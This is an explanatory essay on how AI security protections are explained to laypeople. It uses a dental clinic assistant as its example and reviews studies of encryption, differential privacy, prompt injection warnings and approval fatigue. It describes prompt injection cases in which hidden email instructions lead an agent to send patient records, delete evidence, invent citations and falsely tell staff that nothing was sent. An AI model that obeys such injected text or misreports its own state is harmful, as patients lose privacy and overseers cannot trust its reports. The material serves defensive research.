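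The vendor doesn't know which specialists the clinic refers patients to, or whether the manager wants the assistant to handle referrals. The vendor could block all outgoing email by default, but a manager who bought the assistant to answer patients would soon turn that setting off, making the choice the default was supposed to spare her. A consultant could choose the settings for her, but would first have to ask what the assistant is for and who may receive records. To answer well, the manager has to know roughly what each setting would let the assistant do.

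This reply covers decisions about access and purpose, such as which accounts to connect, who may receive what and which tasks to hand over. It doesn't give anyone in the clinic a reason to learn how a classifier works. It also applies more to the manager than to the receptionist, who has few security decisions left if the manager has drawn up a good address list. Better defaults could leave the manager with fewer decisions too. An assistant made for dental practices might come with a list of registered dentists, so that she only had to decide about exceptions.

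### Consent and accountability

The people who rely on a protection would have a claim to an explanation even if understanding it prevented no harm, perhaps because the filters already caught everything that a careful person would catch. The manager accepts a risk when she connects the clinic's inbox, and her acceptance means little if she doesn't know what the risk is. *Beyond PII* makes this point about privacy, saying that people who misunderstand how chatbots work are less able to give informed consent.

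The manager also accepts the risk on behalf of her patients, who gave their forms to the clinic without knowing that an AI system would read them. A patient who asks what would stop the assistant from emailing her records to a stranger deserves an answer, and the manager can give one only if she understands the protection herself.

Accountability raises a related problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people who program with agents and remain responsible for code they did not write or closely follow. They could not always evaluate the code, and the paper warns that they may then rely on signs such as whether it looks plausible and passes checks. It concludes that giving users the final approval does not by itself create meaningful responsibility, because they can be formally responsible without understanding enough to exercise that responsibility. The receptionist is in this position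 if he has to approve emails but the request shows him only the names of the attachments, because the log will show that he clicked "Allow" even if he had no way to tell that a file was the wrong one.

The clinic could explain more to the receptionist, or it could blame him less. Banking law offers a model for the second option. Herley describes a US rule, Regulation E, that limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovering it. The bank cannot charge more for carelessness, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Customers can therefore avoid ruinous losses without understanding fraud controls. An AI vendor could similarly accept liability for what its assistant sends, which would be fairer to the receptionist. This would help patients less, because leaked medical records cannot be made private again in the way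 that a bank can replace stolen money.

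## Explaining a mechanism in words, pictures and analogies

A structural explanation of a security measure describes how the mechanism works inside, while a functional explanation describes what it does for the reader and its limits. *Metaphors considered harmful?* (Demjaha, Spring and colleagues, 2018) borrows this distinction from diSessa's earlier work on how people understand computers. The paper describes a functional model as one that covers only the properties of a system that a person needs for a real task.

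### Two explanations of the clinic's email filter

Suppose the vendor wants to explain the filter that checks the clinic's incoming email. A structural explanation might read:

> Before your assistant reads an email, a second language model searches it for passages that resemble instructions to an AI system and deletes them. Your assistant receives the rest.

A functional explanation of the same filter might read:

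> This filter removes many of the hidden instructions that could make your assistant send records to a stranger. It misses some, and it does not detect false claims in ordinary emails. Before you approve an outgoing message, check the recipient and open its attachments.

A reader could infer different things from each:

| Question | Structural explanation | Functional explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Can a hidden instruction still get through? | Unclear, and "deletes them" sounds as if it always works | Yes |
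| Will the filter stop an email that falsely claims a patient agreed to a transfer? | Probably not, if the reader notices that the email contains no instructions to an AI system | No |
| Could the filter delete part of a genuine email? | Yes, if a patient's request resembles an instruction | Unclear |
| What does the receptionist still have to check? | Unclear | The recipient and the attachments |

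The functional explanation is better for the receptionist because he can act on it without working anything out. The structural one has an advantage when something unexpected happens, such as a patient's message arriving with a sentence missing. *Peeking Into the Black Box* (2021) argues that functional models are the more promising starting point for non-experts because they are less complex and build on tasks people already know. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation on laypeople, mostly for encryption and a statistical technique called differential privacy.

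### End-to-end encryption

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it only on the recipient's. The company that carries the message can't read it, but anyone who breaks into either phone can.

Few users can explain end-to-end encryption. Demjaha and colleagues searched the transcripts of 98 interviews with users of encrypted apps and found 45 passages about it. The three researchers who rated these passages agreed that only four were sufficient. The team then wrote five metaphors, some based on the users' own words. One compared encryption to a special language for which only the two people in the conversation have the dictionary. Another compared a message to a colour that the sender mixes with a secret second colour.

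To choose among the metaphors, the team compared what each one implied with what encryption does. They were especially wary of "conceptual baggage", meaning features that a metaphor implies but the system lacks. For example, mixed colours are hard to separate, so the colour metaphor might lead a reader to conclude that the recipient can't recover the message.

The team tested its three best metaphors and two descriptions from real apps on 211 people in the UK. Each person marked the same four statements about encrypted messaging as true or false before and after reading one description. None of the five descriptions significantly improved understanding overall.

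After reading WhatsApp's description of end-to-end encryption, participants knew more about what it protects but less about its limits, and the gains and losses were equal. The description said that encryption kept the app's makers and third parties from reading messages or listening to calls. Nine more of the 36 participants then knew that only the sender and the recipient could read a message, but nine fewer knew that someone who hacked the phone could read it too. Four more knew that nobody else could send messages in their name, but four fewer knew that outsiders could still find out that messages had been sent.

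Demjaha and colleagues conclude that the app makers' descriptions harmed understanding and that their own metaphors did less harm. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because no description significantly outperformed any other in pairwise comparisons. Every participant read some description, so it's unclear how many would have changed their answers on a second attempt anyway.

In *Evaluating In-Workflow Messages for Improving Mental Models of End-to-End Encryption*, Akgul, Bai and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They wrote short educational messages to appear inside a messaging app, and in a survey of 461 people, the messages improved understanding of several key concepts. But the survey showed the messages on their own, and people may pay less attention to them during a conversation.

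### Differential privacy

Differential privacy lets an organisation publish statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn from them about one member. It works by adding random noise. Suppose the clinic's patients take part in a regional study of smoking. With differential privacy, the published number of smokers would be slightly wrong on purpose, so that nobody could work out from it whether a particular patient smokes. An analysis A is differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's entry, and for any set of possible results S,

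Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The protection is stronger when the numbers ε and δ are smaller. For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, changing one patient's entry can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

This definition is exact, but a patient would also want to know who adds the noise. In the central model, the study's organisers collect everyone's true answers and add noise only to what they publish. In the local model, each patient's own device adds noise before sending anything. A hacker who broke into the organisers' computers would get true answers under the central model but only noisy ones under the local model.

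Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers. Most did not indicate which model of differential privacy they referred to. The researchers condensed them into six typical descriptions and surveyed 1,208 people, who imagined being asked to share their salary or medical records. Some read one of the descriptions, others read none, and all then judged whether their information could leak in each of six ways, such as through a hack or a court order.

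Every description made people more confident that at least one kind of leak would not happen, but which kind depended on the wording. The description with the broadest effect stated that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". It made the odds that a reader would rule out a leak through hacking 2.6 times as high. Readers are right to rule out that leak under the local model, but not under the central one. Overall, people were right about roughly half of the leaks under the central model, about as many as if they had guessed, and fewer under the local model.

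None of the descriptions made people more willing to share their data. Yet in a separate survey by the same team, people who worried about hacking were much more willing to share when they were told there was no risk of it. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a description often addresses a leak that its reader doesn't worry about. They recommend listing the possible leaks, as a food label lists nutrients.

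Readers can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it. In a pilot study with 20 participants, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) found that people rated two descriptions of differential privacy as easy to understand. But when the researchers asked how the technique reduces the usefulness of the data, nobody who had read one description answered correctly, and only 10% of those who had read the other did. The sample was tiny, but a vendor that only asks customers whether its help page is clear could be misled in the same way.

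Pictures have not solved the problem either. After an earlier study found that laypeople did not understand from text how noise protects people, Xiong, Wu and Wang (2022) drew illustrations of the process and tested them in two experiments with 595 participants, reported in *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models*. *Models Matter* (2024) also tried diagrams but dropped them because they kept confusing people. It suggests that diagrams of how data flows may emphasise the process at the expense of what it means for the reader. Its participants mostly liked privacy labels, which they found simple and clear, but they still wanted to know something about how the technique worked, so the researchers added a short text explaining it.

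### Stating the threat and the limit

A more recent study, *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026), tried to find out which sentences help in an explanation of the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that shields a program and its data from other software on the same machine. It surveyed 966 people in the United States, few of whom had heard of the technology. The first survey compared 12 explanations. Some used technical language and others plain language, and half included a sentence about the threat of malicious software elsewhere on the computer.

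Plain language helped people understand who could access the data, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios tested. Naming the threat helped more, raising the odds of a correct answer about malicious software by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 in three scenarios. The question partly tested memory, since the sentence naming the threat contained the answer, but the result suggests that stating a threat directly helps some readers.

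People did much worse when they had to work something out. In the first survey, 87.2% of people knew that the research or development team could access the data, but only 57.2% concluded that members of that team could steal it. Across all the questions, 86.5% of answers about what the technology does were correct, compared with 71.5% of answers about its limits. McCall and colleagues can't tell whether limits are harder to grasp or these questions required more inference. In either case, an explanation should state the important limits outright.

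Adding more detail did not reliably help. In the second survey, some participants also received answers to frequently asked questions, including how the technology works. These answers helped with some questions about what the technology does but seemed to hurt understanding of its limits. Only two of the 40 comparisons on limits were statistically significant, which is weak evidence, but 32 of the 40 pointed toward worse understanding. The extra material may have made the technology seem more powerful in general. Akgul and colleagues similarly thought their messages might have slightly oversold encryption.

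The explanations affected people's feelings about the technology more than their decisions. Among those who received any information about it, 80.3% said its use made them feel their data was definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those who received none. But the informed group was hardly more willing to join the medical study or buy the smart home device described in the survey. Many people had worries that the technology does not address, such as whether a company would sell their data. A few were suspicious of the word "trusted" in its name. A vendor should therefore not judge an explanation by whether it persuades customers, because a customer may understand the protection perfectly and still have good reasons to refuse.

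### Analogies for prompt injection

Laypeople have no everyday picture of prompt injection, so writers often explain it by analogy. OpenAI describes it as a type of social engineering, which means manipulating someone into acting against their own interest, and compares it to phishing emails. David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and suggests developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with broad privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who has fewer.

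Neither source reports testing its analogy on readers. But the method that Demjaha and colleagues used for encryption also works here, by separating the correct inferences from the baggage:

| Analogy | Correct inferences | False inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and social engineering | The attack works through persuasive text, and attackers can keep rewording it | The receptionist is safe as long as he doesn't click on anything; the assistant will grow suspicious after several attempts |
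| SQL injection | Text that the system should only read can end up controlling it | Developers already have a complete fix, so a software update will solve the problem |
| Confusable deputy | The damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do | The assistant has a human deputy's judgement and will learn from its mistakes |

The phishing analogy suits the receptionist because he already knows that a convincing email can be a lie. The analogy needs correcting, though, because this attack targets the AI assistant and can succeed before he sees the email.

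The SQL analogy would mean little to him, but it can mislead people with more training. David C has noticed that many security professionals with experience of web applications assume prompt injection is conceptually similar to SQL injection. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites because developers adopted better methods. A consultant who reasons from this history might tell the clinic's manager to buy a product that claims to stop prompt injection, but David C warns against any such product.

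The deputy analogy is the most useful for the manager because it bears on a decision she makes. She can use it to ask what would happen if the attacker could use the assistant's tools directly. If he could email every patient's records to himself, she should restrict the tools or keep the records away from the assistant. David C goes further and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. The manager doesn't need the technical term. She could think of the assistant as a temporary worker who believes every convincing letter, and decide which keys to give that worker. This comparison can also mislead, since a temporary worker would probably be more careful after one bad experience.

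It may be safest to introduce the attack with an analogy and then say literally where the analogy fails. McCall and colleagues cite a study by Karegar and colleagues in which metaphors helped people understand differential privacy but could also cause misconceptions. One sentence after the phishing comparison, such as "The assistant can be fooled before you open the email", would remove the most dangerous misconception, that the attack only works if the user opens the email.

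### Asking a chatbot to explain

People can also ask a chatbot about security and get answers tailored to what they want to know. *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?* (Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh, 2025) tested this in daily life with 51 people, who used a browser extension that answered security questions using OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants asked at least two questions a day on ten days, and each evening they reported whether they had followed the advice.

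Half of the participants got GPT-4's ordinary answers. For the others, the extension added a hidden request to each question, asking the model to take into account that the user was not an expert and to explain the risks of ignoring its advice. With this request, 51.4% reported that they had followed the advice, compared with 40.2% without it. The paper describes these figures as shares of participants, but a difference of that size among 51 people would not be statistically significant. They are more likely shares of the 1,045 answers that participants rated. Including advice that participants planned to follow, the figures rose to 81% with the request and 67% without it.

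This is a substantial improvement from a very small change, although the result relies on people's own reports. Participants also had a daily quota of questions, so some may have asked about things they would not otherwise have looked up. The study measured whether people acted on the advice, which they could do without understanding it. An assistant that stresses the danger of ignoring its advice would presumably also persuade more people to follow bad advice.

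Duesterwald and colleagues judged the answers in their study accurate, but Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, found more problems when they asked models from OpenAI, Google and Meta 900 security questions. The models did well on general knowledge, but they gave outdated advice about passwords and sometimes overstated what products can do. For example, they recommended virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's internet traffic, as protection against phishing. The researchers suspect that marketing material may have influenced the models. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they can still learn from advertisements.

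### Asking an assistant about its own protections

Neither study asked the models about the protections around themselves, which is harder to answer. Suppose the receptionist asks the clinic's assistant, "Can you email records to someone who isn't on the approved list?" The email system, not the model, enforces that list, so the assistant can answer reliably only if the vendor has given it access to the current settings. Otherwise it may rely on its training, which could describe an older version of the product, or on an instruction that the manager has since changed. The answer would probably sound equally confident whichever source it used.

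Even if the assistant could read its settings, its answer would not be reliable if it had been compromised. The insurer's email from the first example could also include an instruction to say, if anyone asks, that the filter is working and that no records have left the clinic. The receptionist's question and the attacker's instruction would reach the model as part of the same text, and either could determine the answer. Asking the assistant whether it has been attacked is like asking a deceived colleague whether anyone has deceived them, except that the attacker may also have dictated the reply.

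Starting a new conversation helps because the malicious email is no longer in the text the model processes. But the email could return if the assistant opens the inbox again or keeps notes between conversations. The receptionist would do better to look in the sent-mail folder and ask the manager to check the settings page. Ordinary software produces the folder and the page, so a manipulated model can't change them unless it has permission to edit them. For the same reason, a vendor should have the software that enforces a protection, rather than the model, display the protection's status.

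The assistant can still help with explanations that someone can check. For example, the manager could paste the vendor's description of the filter into a new conversation and ask what she still has to do herself. If the assistant mentions a check or a limit, she can look for it in the vendor's text. But the answer isn't evidence that the filter is switched on.

### What carries over from encryption to AI

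None of these experiments tested an explanation of an AI protection. Their results should apply most directly to the clinic's rule-based protections, which, like encryption, do one definite thing every time. A description of the address list, like one of encryption, can be simply true or false. If people didn't realise that a team with access to data could steal it, the receptionist may not work out that an attacker could use a listed dentist's mailbox. The card beside his keyboard therefore has to mention this risk.

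The finding that people have trouble inferring limits probably applies to statistical protections too. On its page for ordinary users, OpenAI describes automated systems that "continuously scan for and block prompt injection attempts in real time". A reader could easily conclude that these systems block every attempt. Further down, OpenAI advises users to stay alert and admits that its tips may not prevent every attack. Stating the limit in the same sentence as the protection would be clearer, for example by writing that the systems "block many attempts but miss some".

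However, the experiments offer little guidance on how to describe a protection that fails unpredictably. The closest case is differential privacy, whose protection is also a matter of degree. But its mathematical bound holds whatever an attacker tries, while a filter's failure rate depends on who is attacking and how often they reword their emails. A better metaphor won't fix this, and giving a percentage has its own problems. The next update may also change the filter and make an accurate explanation false.

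The readers also differ in what they have to do. McCall and colleagues point out that trusted execution environments are hidden from users, so they wanted their explanations to improve transparency and comfort more than to change behaviour. Someone who misunderstands such an environment usually has no task to get wrong, whereas the filter leaves the receptionist to check recipients and attachments. To find out whether an explanation of the filter works, researchers would have to see whether he still opens the attachments after reading it.

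## Warnings and risk labels

A warning appears when a danger may be present, while a risk label stays on a feature whether or not anything is wrong. Vendors use both to reach people who will never read an explanation, or who read one months ago and now have a patient waiting.

Apple added a warning to Terminal, the Mac program in which people type commands directly to the computer. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports that when someone pastes in a command that could be harmful, the Mac shows a message headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked". The message explains that the computer has not been harmed and that scammers often encourage people to paste such text. Users therefore learn what was blocked and why when they try to paste the command.

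In the clinic, a label above the assistant's chat window might read, "This assistant may follow instructions hidden in emails." Because that is always true, the label can't help the receptionist tell the insurer's email from forty harmless ones. He could act on a warning that read, "The assistant is about to send 31 files to an address the clinic has never written to." But software has to detect a danger before it can warn anyone, and it will miss some attacks. A vendor can add a label without detecting an attack, as long as it knows the feature is risky.

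### The HAT-Lab experiment

*Are You Sure?*, a February 2026 study of whether people notice attacks on their agents, compared two labels with a warning. The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people to work in it for about 40 minutes. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or comparing travel options, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Nobody told the participants about the attacks beforehand. In the email task, which resembles the clinic's case, a malicious message contained instructions for the agent to collect personal information from other emails, send it to the attacker, and delete both the message and the reply.

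Researchers showed one group a disclaimer once, at the start. A second group saw an icon and a short reminder with every answer. The third group got an alert when the agent's output looked suspicious and had to acknowledge it before continuing. When later asked whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of the disclaimer group answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% of the reminder group and 25.0% of the alert group. Only 24% of the disclaimer group had noticed the disclaimer.

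The paper describes these rates as shares of participants, but they are more likely shares of completed tasks. It also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, which is higher than any of the three rates.

Answering "yes" or "unsure" was also an easy test to pass. Someone who had just dismissed an alert had an obvious reason to answer "yes". Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often an alert makes people suspicious of honest work. Describing the attack correctly was harder. The success rate rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert, which is a large improvement but still means people failed about five times in six.

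The alert helped most in tasks where people could check the output quickly:

| Task | What the attack did | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Made the agent invent its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | Put an odd spelling into the letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | Leaked personal information and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | Added $10 to a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |

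These figures are rough because the results tables list only 60 people in the alert group. If about 20 of them did each task, 15% is three people. But the pattern makes sense, because an odd spelling is visible in the letter, while a leaked email is hard to find once the agent has deleted it. An alert in the clinic should therefore show the receptionist the recipient and the files, so he doesn't have to look for them.

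Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants said they at least moderately trusted AI systems to do tasks correctly, and 96.4% were at least moderately confident that they could spot problems. Their confidence did not predict whether they noticed attacks. The more confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks and the less confident 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than the others. With the disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for these professionals and 9.6% for everyone else. With the alert, they were 22.2% and 26.5%. The researchers suggest that professionals judge the quality of an agent's work and take the process behind it for granted. Because the alert group included only 21 professionals and the paper gives no significance test for these gaps, the results are stronger evidence that technical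 training doesn't help people notice attacks than that it makes them worse at it.

The comparison between the messages has weaknesses too. Every group saw a message, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without one. The method section reports random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the tables are right, the groups were not balanced as the researchers intended. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. This is a smaller weakness because the experiment measured what people noticed after an attack had succeeded, but a newer model might explain its work in ways that make deception easier or harder to spot.

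### Greater trust after a warning

Some people who missed the attacks reported trusting AI systems more afterward, with larger increases among those who had seen the reminder or the alert than among those who had seen only the disclaimer. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This person apparently took it as a sign of a well-guarded system and saw no reason to check the output more closely.

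If this reaction is common, it undermines the case for making protections visible, which assumes that people who see a protection will also learn its limits. If they conclude instead that somebody is taking care of security, showing them the protection encourages over-reliance, and they might have been more careful had it stayed hidden. The clinic's receptionist might acknowledge Monday's alert, find nothing wrong, and check fewer attachments before opening them on Tuesday because he now believes the system will protect him.

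The experiment can't show that warnings raise trust in this way. People who noticed attacks had been less trusting from the start, so the alert may have helped sceptical people notice the attacks without changing anyone's trust. The people who missed the attacks would then be a more trusting group. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare everyone who saw the alert with everyone who did not, and include a group that saw no warning.

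User ratings are no better a guide to whether a warning works. Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the attacks rated the pleasantness of the experience 4.59 out of 5, while those who noticed them rated it 3.96. The researchers treat the alert group's high ratings as evidence that users value a useful interruption, but the alert had failed to help the people who gave the highest ratings. Real-time warnings were also the protection participants requested most often (61.1%). A vendor relying on customer feedback could easily keep a warning that comforts people without protecting them.

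Catching an attack may teach people more than reading about one. Over 90% of participants who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. That is only a stated intention, but the clinic's manager could easily test the idea by sending the assistant a harmless email with hidden instructions and letting the receptionist see what it does.

### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

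In February 2026, OpenAI began putting a standard "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding assistant Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that some features that use a network bring risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. In Codex, the label appears on the screen where a developer turns on internet access, next to an explanation of what changes, what risks the access may introduce and when it is appropriate.

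This is a sensible place for a label because the person reading it is about to make the decision, and the same screen offers a safer option, a list that limits which websites Codex may reach. A similar label on the clinic's settings page would help the manager when she connects the inbox, but it would do little for the receptionist, who never opens that page.

The manager can't tell from the word "elevated" alone what the risk is higher than, or whether to expect trouble once a month or once a century. She might also assume that another feature is safe because it has no label.

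OpenAI promises to remove the label from a feature once it decides that security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. Removing outdated labels should make the remaining ones more informative, because users learn little from a label that appears on everything, as happened with the browser padlock. But the announcement sets no threshold for "sufficiently", and OpenAI, which makes the decision, has a commercial interest in making its features look safe. A manager who noticed that a label was gone would not know whether attacks had become rare or OpenAI had become more tolerant of them. OpenAI could help by replacing the label for a few weeks with a note explaining what had changed.

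### Microsoft's warning about agents in Windows

In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a Windows feature that gives agents their own account and workspace on a PC. The feature is off by default, and its support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), warns that a prompt injection in a document or on the screen can lead an agent to leak data or install malware.

Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reported that in November the page advised people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The version updated in December recommends reading the page and understanding those implications. Both versions leave people to judge whether they understand the implications, but HAT-Lab's confident participants were no better than the others at noticing attacks.

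The warning drew criticism in the technology press. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* criticized Microsoft for "quietly" warning users in a sentence buried in a support document. This criticism is a little unfair, because Microsoft had described the same risk in an October blog post, *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), and Windows also shows a warning during setup.

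PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* raised a more serious problem: when an administrator turns the feature on, which only an administrator can do, it is on for every user of the computer. If the clinic's manager turned it on for the front-desk PC, she would see the setup warning, but the receptionist might log in under his own account and never learn that anything had changed.

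Microsoft has also changed the feature itself. At first, turning it on gave agents access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads. In later test versions, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests files from those folders. This probably helps the receptionist more than a better-worded warning would, because Windows now asks the person whose files are involved.

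### Apple's warning about Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access is a Mac permission that lets backup software copy everything on the computer. It covers all files, including data that belongs to Mail, Messages and Safari (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). An agent with this permission can also interpret what it reads and act on it. According to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, agents such as OpenClaw and Meta's Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access.

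In October 2026 Apple warned that some developers were exposing everything on people's computers "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Shortly before, a technology columnist had found that Muse could read his messages although he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that he must have opted in. Both could be right, since people can click "Allow" without realising what they have allowed.

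The following month Apple added new screens to macOS 27.3 beta 2, a test version of its operating system. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes the main message as "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from [app name]". Tsai (2026) describes the steps in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. The default button, "Choose Folders", limits the app to folders that the user selects. To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" and then a separate red OK button for each type of data before turning on Full Disk Access, which also requires a password.

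These screens are clearer than the words "Elevated Risk". They name the protection that will stop working and list what the app could do, such as deleting or exporting all the user's data. In the experiments on encryption and secure hardware, people had trouble working out such limits for themselves. The default button also protects people who don't read the screen.

The user still has to know which folders an agent needs. Tsai points out that apps can't tell the system which folders they need, so they have to explain this in their own instructions. Apple advises people who are unsure to contact the app's developer, who may well prefer more access. Among the reactions Tsai collects from other Mac users, Kevin Grant doubted that people would understand the implications of their choices, while the writer John Gruber thought the changes added clarity and gave people more control. These are first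 impressions, and only a test with ordinary users could settle the disagreement.

Permissions granted earlier remain in effect, so someone whose agent already has Full Disk Access will not go through the new screens. However, the settings page now shows a red stop sign beside any app with that access.

### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, a tendency called habituation. Apple ran into this problem when a 2024 test version of macOS kept asking people to confirm that apps could record their screen. TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia’s Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) reports that the question returned every week and after every restart, even for a screenshot program the writer used constantly. He argued that the repeated prompts made people less aware of security. The button that opened the system settings didn't help, because the settings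 didn't explain the request any further.

The 2026 test version has a similar problem. It shows an indicator in the menu bar whenever an app controls another through a system-level permission. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports complaints from several early testers that they could not dismiss it. One found it "super annoying" for apps that already had permission, such as those that arrange windows. Users who see the indicator all day because of a harmless program will probably pay little attention to it when an agent triggers it.

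Even a warning that appears only when software detects a danger can become routine if most of its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are genuine is

(p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of emails that are malicious, d is the share of malicious emails that the software detects, and f is the share of harmless emails that set it off by mistake. Suppose the clinic receives 200 emails each working day and one in 10,000 is malicious. If the software detects 90% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. The receptionist would see about two false alarms a day and a genuine one roughly every eleven weeks. If he learned to dismiss them all, he would be right more than 99% of the time.

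Detecting more attacks would barely change this, because false alarms far outnumber genuine ones. If the software instead wrongly flagged only one harmless email in 10,000, nearly half of its alarms would be genuine. A vendor could also warn only about unusual actions, such as sending files to a new address, which should be much rarer than strangely worded emails.

HAT-Lab can't show how quickly people tire of a warning, because each participant took part for only about 40 minutes. The reminder that accompanied every answer might be much less effective after six months at the front desk. The alert might stay effective longer if it appeared rarely, but testing that would require following people for months.

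### Who accepts the risk

Warnings can protect the company that writes them as well as the people who read them. Once a user has clicked through a list of dangers, the company can answer any complaint by saying that the user agreed, much as Meta did in the dispute about Muse. Adding a warning is also cheaper than making the product safer. On this view, a company that tells people to turn on a feature only if they understand its dangers is leaving them to manage risks that its own engineers have not finished addressing.

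In its announcement of the labels, OpenAI makes the opposing argument that some users may be comfortable with the remaining risk and should be able to decide for themselves. This is reasonable for someone who runs an agent on a spare computer with no private files. A ban would deprive that person of a useful tool, and if something went wrong, the loss would be mostly their own.

The argument is much weaker when the loss falls on someone else. In its October statement, printed in full in No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing a Warning Against Users Giving Their AI*, Apple points out that Full Disk Access can also compromise the privacy of the people a user communicates with. Those people never see the warning. In the clinic they are the patients, and the manager can't accept the risk to their records just by clicking a red button.

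A fair warning also requires a real alternative. Apple offers one by letting people share selected folders, and Codex offers one through its list of permitted websites. If the only choices are to accept every danger or give up the product, a busy manager will probably accept, and the vendor will learn little from her click about whether she understood the warning. The vendor should therefore reduce the danger as far as it can before asking anyone to accept what remains. For patient records, that means leaving the records disconnected by default, so that less is at risk if a receptionist misses the warning.

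## Approval requests and rules set in advance

Even if the clinic's AI assistant has followed the instructions in the insurer's email, the receptionist can still stop the patients' records from being sent by clicking "Deny" on the approval request. He will do so only if the request shows what is wrong with the outgoing message, he understands it, and he is still paying attention after the other requests he has answered that day.

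The manager can avoid some of these decisions in two other ways. He can set a standing rule for whether the assistant may always do something, must ask each time, or may never do it. He can also let an automated reviewer decide for him.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who answer many requests stop looking closely at what they approve. The largest set of figures on it comes from Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing and running software on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In March the company had reported 93%.

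A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Most requests are probably harmless, so someone who read every one might also approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The two rates measure partly different things, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different approach. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more when the question is about their own goals. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

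Anthropic also ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode, the company's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

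| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the reviewer, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but not why they missed about five in six dangerous commands early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test could do damage.

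That assumption would have been reasonable. The testers had little to lose because they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests they refused. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default, and an agent that can work for hours without interruption is a more useful product. The experiment is good evidence that people miss dangerous requests while they are busy with something else, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many they would catch on their own computers.

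The company's data from real use are consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

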